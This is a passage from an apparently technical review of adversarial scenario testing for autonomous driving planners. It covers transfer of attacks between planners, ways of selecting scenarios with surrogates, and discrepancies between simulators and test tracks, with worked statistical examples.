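Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, tested DiffusionDrive and three variants of GTRS, a planner that scores thousands of stored trajectories and drives the best one. They applied alterations made for one planner to the others. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS variants, though their table gives figures only for transfer among the GTRS variants. That transfer was partial. An alteration made for GTRS-DP lowered the driving score of GTRS-Dense from 0.86 to 0.78, while one made for GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 0.57, so about 30% of the effect carried over. About 9% carried over in the other direction. The collision rates fit a test set of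 79 scenes, so the counts are small. GTRS-Dense had three more collisions under the transferred alteration and eleven more under its own.

The GTRS variants share an image network, an input resolution and a module that builds the top-down view. Bouzidi and colleagues credit these shared parts for the transfer within the family. This is reasonable, but DiffusionDrive has a different image network and trajectory decoder and works with a quarter as many pixels, so the comparison can't show which difference blocks transfer between GTRS and DiffusionDrive.

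Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied three models that describe a scene in words and recommend an action (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD). Altered roadside images made for one model also misled the others, with transfer rates between 0.73 and 0.92. This measure is more generous than the transfer ratio because it divides the attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the source, and doesn't subtract the unsafe recommendations that a model makes without an attack. Dividing instead by the success rate of attacks made for the target gives 0.69 to 0.96 for the crosswalk scenario. If a model made unsafe recommendations 30% of the time without any attack, subtracting them would lower the 0.69 to 0.52. Each pair of models had only five trials per scenario, and no control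 used an arbitrary image. Bouzidi and colleagues included such a control for their physical attacks, and the arbitrary image left most collision rates almost unchanged.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar image encoders, and they group Dolphins with LeapVAD, separately from OmniDrive. But they list a different encoder for each model, and the highest transfer ratio, after the change of denominator, is from OmniDrive to LeapVAD. The three encoders may have learned similar features from similar pretraining, which would explain high transfer among all three models, but nobody has isolated this effect.

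In both studies, high transfer goes with shared image processing, even though their headline numbers differ. Fernandez and colleagues' models received identical camera images and had the same simple choice of action, while DiffusionDrive and GTRS process the image differently from the first step.

This doesn't carry over directly to adversarial traffic. Two planners with unrelated image networks still face the same car in the same place, so the lack of transfer between DiffusionDrive and GTRS isn't evidence that different architectures protect against dangerous traffic. An altered image also can't make a scene unsolvable, because a driver who ignores the alteration can drive on safely. If the same alteration fools two planners, they share a weakness, but two planners may crash in the same traffic only because the scene is hard.

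### Separating shared difficulty from shared weakness

An experiment that separates the two needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on either planner. For a cut-in, the tester can use the braking that a driver with a fixed reaction time would need:

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\,\rho)}$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a gap of 20 metres requires braking at 3.3 m/s², and a gap of 13 metres requires 6.3 m/s². The tester collects solvable scenarios without looking at which planner fails in them and sorts them into narrow bands of difficulty. Both planners then run in closed loop on all of the scenarios, with the adversary's timing adjusted to each planner.

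If two planners fail in the same scenarios only because those scenarios are difficult, their failures should be independent within a band of similar difficulty. If each planner fails in half of the scenarios in a band, both should fail together in about 25%. If they fail together in 35%, the extra ten percentage points suggest a shared weakness. Detecting a ten-point excess with 80% probability takes about 50 scenarios per band, and detecting a five-point excess takes about 200.

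Some scenarios will be harder than their band suggests, and these will make any two planners fail together. The tester can check for this by adding a planner of a very different kind, such as a car-following rule. If two learned planners share more failures with each other than either shares with the rule, errors in the difficulty measure are unlikely to be the whole reason. Training two architectures on each of two data sets would then show whether planners share more failures when they have the same training data or the same architecture. With five bands of 200 scenarios, the four trained planners and the rule would need 5,000 runs, or about 83 hours at one minute per run.

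## Choosing scenarios for a stack that cannot be searched

An outside tester will rarely get 5,000 runs on a commercial stack. With no-query access, the tester has to finish the scenarios before the stack drives through any of them, and may then get twenty or a hundred runs. The tester can still search open planners without limit, but the best choice of scenarios to run on the commercial stack depends on how closely it resembles those planners. Each method below makes a different assumption about that resemblance.

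### Keeping what defeats several planners

The simplest method is to run a large pool of scenarios on several open planners and keep those that defeat more than one. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, did this in CARLA. They started from eight situations that often precede crashes, according to the US road-safety agency, and designed ten routes for each. Four generators then produced 3,140 scenarios:

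- Learning-to-Collide uses reinforcement learning to choose where the other road user starts.
- AdvSim changes the other vehicle's path with Bayesian optimization.
- CARLA's own scenario generator follows hand-written rules and tries out parameter values on a grid.
- Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for a path under constraints such as traffic rules.

Generators that needed a planner to search against used a surrogate trained with SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Xu, Ding and colleagues then ran all the scenarios on four planners, each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO), and kept the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two planners collided. *Challenger* uses a looser filter, which keeps a scene if at least one planner fails.

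The share of scenarios that passed varied widely between situations:

| Situation | Lowest share among the four generators | Highest share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle passing | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Lane changing | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Unprotected left turn | 69% | 87% | 82% |
| Crossing negotiation | 58% | 90% | 75% |
| Red-light running | 42% | 100% | 74% |
| Right turn | 53% | 92% | 73% |
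| Straight obstacle | 41% | 68% | 57% |
| Turning obstacle | 13% | 76% | 41% |

Xu, Ding and colleagues conclude that some scenarios transfer better than others. The planners' limited input probably explains part of this pattern. The versions used for selection, like the planners in ScenePilot's tests, receive only four numbers and can't detect a car coming from the side, which a stack with cameras all around can do. Collisions that no driver could avoid also pass the filter easily.

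Among the generators, CARLA's rule-based one had the highest share of scenarios that passed (85.5%), although Adversarial Trajectory Optimization made the surrogate collide more often (73% against 67%). Xu, Ding and colleagues take the 85.5% as the share that causes collisions in unseen planners, which is too generous because one of the four planners was trained with SAC, like the surrogate.

They then used the selected scenarios to rank the same four planners they had used to select them. The set includes every scenario that defeats the other three planners but none that defeats only PPO, so it probably hides some of PPO's weaknesses. PPO collided in 60% of the selected scenarios and the others in 78% to 83%. A fairer test would select scenarios with three planners, run the fourth on them, and repeat this with each planner as the fourth. The fourth planner's collision rate on the unfiltered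 pool would serve as the control. The runs needed already exist, and the result would show how well a set chosen this way works on a planner that was not used to choose it.

### What the selected set leaves out

Selecting scenarios by agreement among source planners favours common failures. As an invented example, suppose a tester has 120 solvable scenarios of four types, three source planners A, B and C, and a target T.

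| Type | Scenarios | Source planners that collide | Scenarios in which T collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late cut-in | 40 | A, B and C | 24 |
| Pedestrian hidden by a parked van | 30 | A | 12 |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 30 | B | 6 |
| Narrow gap between parked cars | 20 | None | 16 |

If the tester keeps only scenarios that defeat at least two source planners, only the cut-ins remain. T collides in 60% of them, compared with 48% of the whole pool, but they include only 24 of T's 58 failures. Accepting scenarios that defeat at least one source planner raises the number to 42 but still excludes the narrow gaps, where T does worst.

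With 20 runs, the tester would find about 12 collisions by running only cut-ins. By running five scenarios of each type, the tester would find about 10 collisions but reveal all four weaknesses.

A real pool might not contain the narrow gaps. If the tester built it by searching against A, B and C, the search would never have returned a scene in which none of them crashes. The stop that Kim and colleagues traced to Apollo's limit of 3.8 metres between lane centres is a failure of this kind. An outside tester would find it only by including lane changes on roads of many widths, whether or not other planners had trouble there. Selecting scenarios by agreement among planners therefore suits a benchmark for comparing many stacks, but not a search for unknown faults in one stack.

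### An adversary that reacts to the new planner

Finished scenarios also have the timing problem, which a reactive adversary policy can reduce by adjusting during the run. The tester trains the policy on an open planner and uses it unchanged on the target. This takes no earlier runs on the target, but the policy has to run in the same simulator as the stack and receive the ego vehicle's position at every step. A company may be less willing to allow that than to replay a scenario file.

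CARS, the method in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, is the most detailed published example. Its adversary has three parts:

1. Every 0.1 seconds, a classifier rates each nearby vehicle on 13 features, such as distance, closing speed and time to collision, and selects the most likely threat. A different vehicle takes over only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row, which happened in 12% to 16% of runs.
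2. A diffusion model trained on nuScenes recordings proposes the selected vehicle's acceleration and turning rate for the next two seconds. At each step it combines eight bell curves, so it can represent several distinct manoeuvres.
3. Reinforcement learning in closed loop then fine-tunes this model against one planner. The reward increases when the adversary approaches the ego vehicle, closes the sideways gap and collides.

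The paper describes responsibility as part of the training objective, but the published reward contains no term for it. After a collision, the responsibility check keeps the adversary's path fixed and replaces the ego vehicle with a careful-driver model, which follows the ego vehicle's path and can only brake. If the model avoids the crash, the check attributes the collision to the tested planner.

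The main careful-driver model comes from UN Regulation 157. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, then increases its braking at 12.65 m/s³ to at most 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs a gap of about 18 metres: 7.5 metres while reacting, 4.5 metres while the braking builds up and 6.1 metres at full braking. A planner that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 12.7 metres. For gaps between these two distances, the check does not count a collision against a planner, even though a quicker one would have avoided it.

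The fixed path can also cause the opposite error. If the careful driver brakes a little earlier than the planner did, the recorded adversary may pass in front of it, but a live adversary would have adjusted its speed. Some collisions may therefore count against the planner only because the recorded adversary could not react.

CARS keeps the adversary fixed and changes the planner that drives the ego vehicle. The table shows the results on nuScenes, with total collisions for the two replacement planners calculated from the published counts and percentages.

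| Planner driving the ego vehicle | Collisions | Attributable under the UN model | Under a Japanese careful-driver model | Under RSS, a formal safety-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner used in training | 408 | 362 (88.7%) | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Simpler version of that planner | 180 | 158 (87.8%) | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| CTG, a different design | 315 | 271 (86.0%) | 80.0% | 92.4% |

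All three planners are research models, and CTG was designed for simulating traffic. The percentages hardly change, but they are shares of the collisions that happened. If all three planners drove the same number of runs, which the paper doesn't state, the number of collisions fell by 56% with the simpler planner and by 23% with CTG. So the adversary may have become much less effective, while the collisions it still caused remained avoidable. The paper gives neither a base rate nor an own-attack rate, so a reader can't calculate a transfer ratio.

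Most of the attributable collisions were not hard to avoid. Of the 362 collisions with the original planner, avoiding 129 required only comfortable braking, while avoiding 26 required nearly emergency braking. By definition, the careful driver avoids all 362 when the adversary's path is fixed. A commercial stack that brakes at least as well would probably avoid many of them too, though nobody has published such a test.

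The share of collisions that count as attributable depends heavily on the choice of careful driver. Under the UN model, only 7.3% of the collisions from STRIVE's search were attributable, although Rempe and colleagues found a way to avoid 86.8% of theirs. They looked for any escape, while the UN model only brakes along a given path after a delay, and the planners also differed. In a test on a German roundabout, where braking alone often doesn't help, the attributable share for CARS fell to 57.5%.

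*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a reactive adversary that needs no training against any planner. The tester picks a vehicle by hand in nuPlan, and a traffic model trained on ordinary driving generates its motion. A formula for danger steers the model at every step, while an independent black-box planner drives the ego vehicle. The tester can change the planner without retraining the adversary, but the adversary can't learn the new planner's weaknesses.

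### Adapting with a few runs

If the tester gets a few dozen runs before the final test, an adversary can learn from them. Xie and colleagues designed AdvDiffuser for this case. It keeps its traffic model fixed and retrains only its small score model for each target.

The traffic model produces the surrounding vehicles' motion by starting from random noise and removing it in several rounds. The score model estimates, for the current traffic state $s$ and a proposed latent vector $\mu$, how much collision reward will follow. Collisions of the ego vehicle raise the reward, and collisions among the other vehicles lower it. In each round, the score model's gradient shifts the proposal:

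$$\mu \;\leftarrow\; \mu + \Sigma\,\nabla_{\mu} Q(s,\mu)$$

$Q$ is the score model's estimate and $\Sigma$ is the noise variance in that round. The variance shrinks to zero at the end, so the early rounds determine most of the attack and the last ones mainly make the motion realistic.

Xie and colleagues first train the score model on recorded traffic, with randomly chosen vehicles as the target. They then run the new planner in a warm-up phase and use the outcomes to update the score model.

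Xie and colleagues raised every new target's collision rate with 90 warm-up steps, but they don't define a step, so the number of runs is unclear. If a step is one complete run and a run takes a minute, the warm-up takes an hour and a half, which a cooperative company could easily allow. But a planner that collides in 8% to 11% of runs, as their rule-based planner did, would collide only about seven to ten times during the warm-up. Having so few collisions to learn from may be one reason the attacks stayed mild. The method also assumes that the fixed traffic model can produce the motion that would expose the target's weakness. If the weakness involves something rare in the recordings, such as a car reversing out of a driveway, retraining the score model won't help much.

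When a scenario has only two variables, the library correction by Feng and colleagues makes better use of a small budget.

### Searching against several surrogates

Without any runs on the target, the tester has to rely on surrogates, and a single surrogate can be badly misleading. *DiffScene* (Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, 2025) built scenarios against a surrogate trained with SAC and ran them on three separately trained planners, which used SAC, PPO and TD3. It compared its method with six others in three situations.

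At crossings, Learning-to-Collide scenarios caused collisions in 58% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 52 percentage points across the three planners. With that average and spread, one planner must have collided almost always, another in about three quarters of runs and the third almost never. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues report that the method was weak against PPO, so a tester targeting PPO would have learned almost nothing from these scenarios.

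Their own method caused collisions in 79% to 87% of runs on average, depending on the situation. The published spread implies that no planner's rate was below about 75% in two of the situations or 62% in the third. None of the planners collided in ordinary traffic. This is good transfer from a single surrogate, but the three planners were trained by reinforcement learning in harmless CARLA traffic, and the main comparison did not include a check that a driver could have avoided the collisions.

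*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenGE, which uses a language model to invent a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, and then moves background vehicles to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. Three planners trained by reinforcement learning collided in 82.0% of its scenarios. The abstract's figure of 31.96% more collisions is the gap, in percentage points, between ScenGE and the average of five competing methods. The best of those reached 75.1%, so ScenGE's lead over it was 6.9 points.

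Liu, Guo and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a driving system based on a large vision-language model. Its driving score, which combines route completion and infractions, fell from 87.7 on harmless routes to 80.4 in the full scenarios, where the spread was 5.5 points. They give no collision rate for LMDrive, so this result is not directly comparable with the collision rates of the simple planners. Still, the seven-point drop suggests that high collision rates among simple planners are weak evidence of how a more capable system will perform.

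Searching against several different surrogates at once should reduce the dependence on any one of them. With $K$ surrogates, the search could maximize the average danger or the smallest danger:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(u;\pi_k), \qquad J_{\min}(u) = \min_k J(u;\pi_k)$$

Averaging over surrogates has a flaw when the score is a distance, as in KING. Suppose that at some moment one surrogate's ego vehicle is 10 metres ahead of the other's. Anywhere on the line between them, an adversary's distances to the two vehicles add up to 10 metres, so moving it closer to either one doesn't change the average. Maximizing the smallest danger across the surrogates avoids this, because the adversary then has to threaten both planners. The search would probably favour scenarios that don't depend on timing, such as blocked lanes. It would also favour collisions that nobody can avoid,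 so the solvability check has to be part of the search. Each step takes $K$ simulations, which is feasible with open planners.

Research on few-shot testing, which estimates a stack's safety from very few runs, uses several surrogates in a related way. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) chooses scenarios so that each one also represents similar scenarios around it, with surrogates supplying the prior information. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) makes the assumption about the target explicit. For every scenario $x$, it takes the target's accident probability to be a weighted mix of the surrogates' probabilities:

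$$P_T(A \mid x) = \sum_i c_i\,P_i(A \mid x), \qquad c_i > 0, \quad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

The invented example above violates this assumption. None of the source planners collides in the narrow gaps, so every mix predicts zero accident probability there, but T collides in 80% of them. In the cut-ins, every mix predicts certain collision, but T collides in only 60%. More surrogates would help only if one of them also failed in narrow gaps. The paper suggests adding noise to the surrogates as another way to describe possible targets, which would at least allow for failures that no surrogate shows.

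### Spreading the runs over types

Because no set of surrogates is sure to cover the target's weaknesses, a tester should reserve some runs for types of scenario in which the surrogates do well. The tester can generate a varied set with a grid of attack types, as in the search by Seyam and colleagues, or write down the types in advance.

Zeng and colleagues derive scenarios from written specifications of each scenario type. On the CommonRoad benchmark, scenarios with a braking lead vehicle raised two learned planners' failure rates by 12 and 17 percentage points over the unedited scenes. Cut-ins raised them by only 4 and 9 points, and the interval for the 4-point increase runs from −3 to 16. A tester who had spent every run on cut-ins would have learned little about the first planner. The number of failures found also depends partly on how severe the tester makes the scenarios. On nuScenes,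 a competing method moved the attacker by a median of 23.7 metres, against 9.4 metres for Zeng and colleagues, and caused more failures. Zeng and colleagues' method caused as many when they raised a single severity setting.

The rarer the failures a tester wants to detect, the fewer scenario types a fixed number of runs can cover. If a stack fails in 40% of the scenarios of one type, six independent runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails in 20%, the tester needs 14 runs for the same chance, so 100 runs cover seven types. Even if all 14 runs of a type succeed, the failure rate for that type could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

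## Moving scenarios to another simulator or a test track

The scenarios in a tester's set usually come from a search in one simulator, but the stack being tested may run in a different simulator or in a real car. The same planner can crash in one of these settings and drive safely through the same scenario in another.

### What changes around the planner

Vehicle dynamics are the most obvious difference. From 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 14.1 metres, and one that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 17.3 metres. A crash in a simulator with weak brakes can become a stop with three metres to spare in another. For a stack that uses cameras or lidar, differences in sensor rendering mean that the same positions produce different sensor data, and the stack may detect a pedestrian a few frames later. Traffic reactions also differ if the scenario file contains only a rule, such as a pedestrian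 who starts walking when the car is 20 metres away, and the simulator's own code determines how the pedestrian walks.

Timing is easy to overlook. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with CARLA running in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 15 m/s moves 2.25 metres in each step, and the planner receives no new data until the next one. A simulator can also give different results when it runs the same scenario twice.

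### A pedestrian warning in two industrial simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system warns the driver about pedestrians but never brakes. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. Five numbers define a scenario: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

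In each simulator, Borg and colleagues ran a genetic search 40 times, for 150 minutes each time, and kept ten scenarios from each run. In all 800 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian came within one metre of each other or within half a second of a collision. A scenario counted as a failure if the system also didn't detect the pedestrian. The searches found 229 failures in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of 400 scenarios in the other simulator.

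| Search ran in | Scenarios rerun in | Failures that were still failures | Detected pedestrians that the system now missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 (0%) |

Failures in PreScan were a poor predictor of failures in Pro-SiVIC, but failures in Pro-SiVIC were an excellent predictor of failures in PreScan. In Pro-SiVIC, the warning system failed in 34% of the scenarios it had failed in PreScan and 22% of those it had handled. Borg and colleagues name the pedestrian's motion, the simulators' sensor models and the warning system's implementation as possible causes of this asymmetry but don't separate their effects. Whether a tester concludes that the two simulators agree would therefore depend on which one they use for the search and which one they use to check the results.

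The system never brakes, so its detections can't affect how the car and the pedestrian move. Yet 125 of PreScan's 400 scenarios were no longer dangerous in Pro-SiVIC, meaning the car and the pedestrian stayed more than a metre apart. Since 396 of the 400 had ended in a collision in PreScan, at least 121 scenarios went from a collision to a clear miss with no change in the system under test. The simulators' motion models are the likely cause, although errors in converting the starting positions could also have contributed.

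Borg and colleagues also looked for conditions that explain the failures in each simulator. The most important one in PreScan was a car speed above 18.9 m/s, while in Pro-SiVIC it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition that held in both simulators was that every scenario with a car speed of at least 20 m/s was a failure. Most individual scenarios found in PreScan would not have reproduced in Pro-SiVIC, but a warning about high speeds would have applied there.

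### Runs that do not repeat

Two simulators may give different results partly because each one's results vary between runs of the same scenario. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same initial conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes as sources of such variation. In Borg and colleagues' Pro-SiVIC set-up, the warning system could not read the simulator's messages fast enough and missed about one in five. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

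Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same software. Estimates of flakiness in driving tests vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one third of the scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky.

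Flaky scenarios, which cause a crash in only some runs, make transfer look worse than it is, because a search keeps the runs that happened to end in a crash. Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios once each, of which 20 always cause a crash, 100 cause one in 30% of runs, and the rest never do. It records about 50 crashes, 20 from the reliable scenarios and 30 from the flaky ones. If the tester reruns these 50 scenarios in the same simulator, only about 29 crash again, or 58%. A second simulator that also reproduces 58% of the crashes therefore does as well as a rerun in the original. The tester needs the repeat rate in the original simulator as a baseline for any other simulator or track.

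Requiring several crashes in a row removes most flaky scenarios. A scenario that causes a crash in 30% of runs has a 0.2% chance of causing five in a row. But one that causes a crash in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance, so the rule would usually discard it even though it reveals a serious fault in the planner. Recording the share of runs that crash in each simulator is better than discarding every scenario with mixed results.

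### Searching in two simulators at once

One way to avoid failures that exist in only one simulator is to use several from the start. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such a pair of simulators digital siblings. They tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane. A scenario is the shape of an empty road, so their results concern steering and images, not adversarial traffic. The method has four steps:

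1. It searches separately in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, for roads on which the network leaves the lane.
2. It groups the roads by number of curves and maximum curvature.
3. It runs the roads found in each simulator in the other one as well.
4. For each group, it multiplies the two failure probabilities. A group in which the network always fails in Udacity and never in BeamNG gets a score of zero.

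To test the method, they compared these scores with failures in a third simulator that models a specific electric car at 1:16 scale. For the Dave-2 network, the combined score had a correlation of 0.71 with the failure rates there, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG alone and 0.58 for Udacity alone. The combined score had a higher correlation than either simulator alone in four of six combinations of network and image type. The gains were small, and for one network BeamNG alone did better (0.73 against 0.70). The main benefit of using two simulators is that a tester avoids relying only on the worse one. The reference was also a simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores predict failures of the physical car.

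In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, a tool that runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre by similar distances in both. The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks on pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which simulates small model cars. They counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the simulators left out of the search. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

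Some of this advantage follows from the definition. A MultiSim failure has already occurred in two simulators and needs to recur in only one more, while a failure found in a single simulator has to recur in two others. For Dave-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. The gain for testers is having fewer invalid failures to sort out afterwards.

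The best pair of simulators also depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of Dave-2's failures were valid, compared with about 26% for TCP, a network that also uses the planned path. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% and 80%. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suggest that BeamNG and Donkey differ mainly in vehicle physics and so expose control errors, while BeamNG and Udacity differ in rendering and expose perception errors. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three networks.

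They also trained a classifier to predict which roads two simulators would disagree on. For Dave-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the groups of roads where the network passed and the groups where it failed. This fits the earlier argument for continuing a search past the first collision.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

If the accurate simulator is too slow for a full search, a tester can look for failures in a fast one and then try to reproduce them. Simple replay often fails because small differences in motion turn the crash into a near miss. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) repairs such near misses with the backward algorithm, which trains a network from a single example of success. Applied to driving, it works roughly like this:

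1. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the likeliest failure, finds a crash in the fast simulator and stores the adversary's actions.
2. The tester replays these actions in the accurate simulator and records every state of the scene.
3. Training starts from a recorded state shortly before the end. The adversary tries variations of the last few actions until it causes a crash.
4. The starting point moves a little earlier and training resumes, until the adversary can cause the crash from the beginning of the scene.

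The paper states that this can significantly reduce the number of accurate simulations. As an invented example, suppose a crash requires the adversary to act correctly in each of three phases, and a random attempt gets each phase right one time in 20. A search from the beginning succeeds once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 runs. The backward algorithm works on one phase at a time and needs about 20 runs for each, or 60 in total. The real saving is usually smaller, because a danger score also guides an ordinary search towards the crash.

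The algorithm also deals with failures that occur only in the fast simulator. If no variation of the final seconds leads to a crash in the accurate simulator, the tester can give up after a few short runs. This works well only if the accurate simulator can start in the middle of a scene, because otherwise every attempt has to replay the scene from the start.

SimFusion chooses which simulator runs each scenario. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested it on two open driving stacks. Autoware Mini ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator with true object positions and a bicycle model of the vehicle. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both the fast and the accurate simulator, then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two would agree. During the search, a scenario goes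 to the fast simulator only if the classifier is at least 80% confident that they will.

The table gives the average number of failures per search, all confirmed in the accurate simulator.

| Situation (time budget) | Fast simulator only | Accurate simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Autoware Mini (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in, Autoware Mini (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 177 |
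| Motorway lane change, FrenetiX (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion used 3,085 runs in the accurate simulator, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by the search in that simulator alone. Collecting the training data took another 592 accurate runs, which lowers the reduction to 18% unless the tester reuses the classifier for later searches.

Most of the additional failures that *SimFusion* reports seem to come from mixing two simulators, although its abstract attributes them to the classifier instead. Choosing the simulator with the classifier produced 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than choosing it at random. The random version must therefore have found about twice as many failures as the search in the accurate simulator alone. The experiment doesn't show why mixing the simulators helps.

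The two simulators agreed on the outcome of 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. These figures overstate how well the simulators match, because most scenarios are harmless in both. Only 1.7% of all scenarios, about ten of the 592, failed in both. The failure rates in each simulator follow from the precision and recall that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues give in a footnote. Two unrelated simulators with these failure rates would agree on about 77.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and about 67% for FrenetiX, which is more than the real pair did for FrenetiX. In this sample, a failure in the fast simulator was almost no evidence of a failure in the accurate one.

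The footnote also seems to have swapped the two stacks, since its figures for Autoware Mini reproduce FrenetiX's agreement rate. According to the text, the fast simulator misses failures more often than it reports false ones, but the footnote's formulas imply the opposite. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues provide a more useful, direct check by running a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator during the search in the accurate one. In the pedestrian situation 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% failed.

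### Generated images and the unmodified scene

Planners trained on real camera images drive badly on ordinary simulator graphics, so testers increasingly use neural networks to generate or translate the images. Biagiola and colleagues used a network to make each simulator's images look like photographs. On these images, the combined score's correlation with failures in the reference simulator was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.71 on plain simulator images. The translation may have added errors. The lane-keeping networks also failed less often on translated images, completing 95% of the test roads instead of 69%, and rarer failures are harder to predict.

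The re-rendered control set for the Challenger scenes isolates the effect of the generated images. Xu and colleagues report that DiffusionDrive's plans collided within three seconds at 0.17% of the moments in the original videos, 0.40% in the re-rendered ones and 3.65% in the adversarial ones. Re-rendering more than doubled the rate but accounts for only about 7% of the total rise. The adversarial scenes barely changed the collision rate within one second, which was 0.07%, against 0.06% in the original videos.

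*Driving in Corner Case* includes the control in every test by running each scene twice, with the planner driving on generated images both times. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat the recorded traffic, and the platform stores the planner's path. A traffic model then proposes 32 paths for one of those vehicles, and the platform chooses the one with the best combination of likelihood, early collision with the planner's stored path and smooth motion. In the second run, the vehicle follows the chosen path.

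A control run in ordinary traffic can't detect errors that matter only in an emergency. An image generator trained on ordinary traffic may draw a car badly when it is two metres away at an unusual angle, a view that hardly ever occurs in the unmodified scene. The platform also updates its images and plan only twice a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres between images, which rarely matters in ordinary traffic but may in a cut-in. To test for rendering errors, the tester can render the adversary at the same distance and angle in a position where it poses no danger, and check whether the planner still detects it.

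### What a track test adds

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) formally specified the scenarios and safety requirements, generated test cases in simulation and selected some to run with an autonomous vehicle at an industrial testing facility. They conclude that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on the track and that testers can systematically measure the gap between simulation and track. This evidence comes from one facility and predates the generated images described above. The more recent comparisons of simulators did not include tests with real cars. Both of SimFusion's driving stacks also run on research cars, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich, but all the runs in that experiment were simulated.

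A tester who wants to measure the gap needs scenarios the planner passed in simulation as well as ones it failed. Suppose a planner fails 100 of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The tester picks 20 failures and 20 passes at random and stages all 40 on a track.

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Passed in simulation | 1 | 19 | 20 |

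The rate of false failures, scenarios that fail in simulation but pass on the track, is 8/20 = 40%. The rate of false passes, scenarios that pass in simulation but fail on the track, is 1/20 = 5%.

It is tempting to add that the simulation caught 12 of the 13 track failures, or 92%. That is wrong because the tester took one in five of the simulated failures to the track but only one in 45 of the passes. Scaled up to the whole pool, the expected number of real failures is 100 × 0.60 = 60 among the simulated failures and 900 × 0.05 = 45 among the passes. The simulation therefore caught

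$$\frac{60}{60 + 45} = 57\%$$

of the real failures. Even this figure is very uncertain. With one failure in 20 runs, the true false-pass rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25% at 95% confidence, so the 900 passes could hide between one and about 220 real failures. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 such runs without a single failure.

The same calculation works with an accurate simulator instead of the track. With Pro-SiVIC as the reference for the scenarios found in PreScan, the false-failure rate is 66% and the false-pass rate is 22%. These rates apply only to near-collisions, because the searches returned nothing else.

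### Why the two errors cost different things

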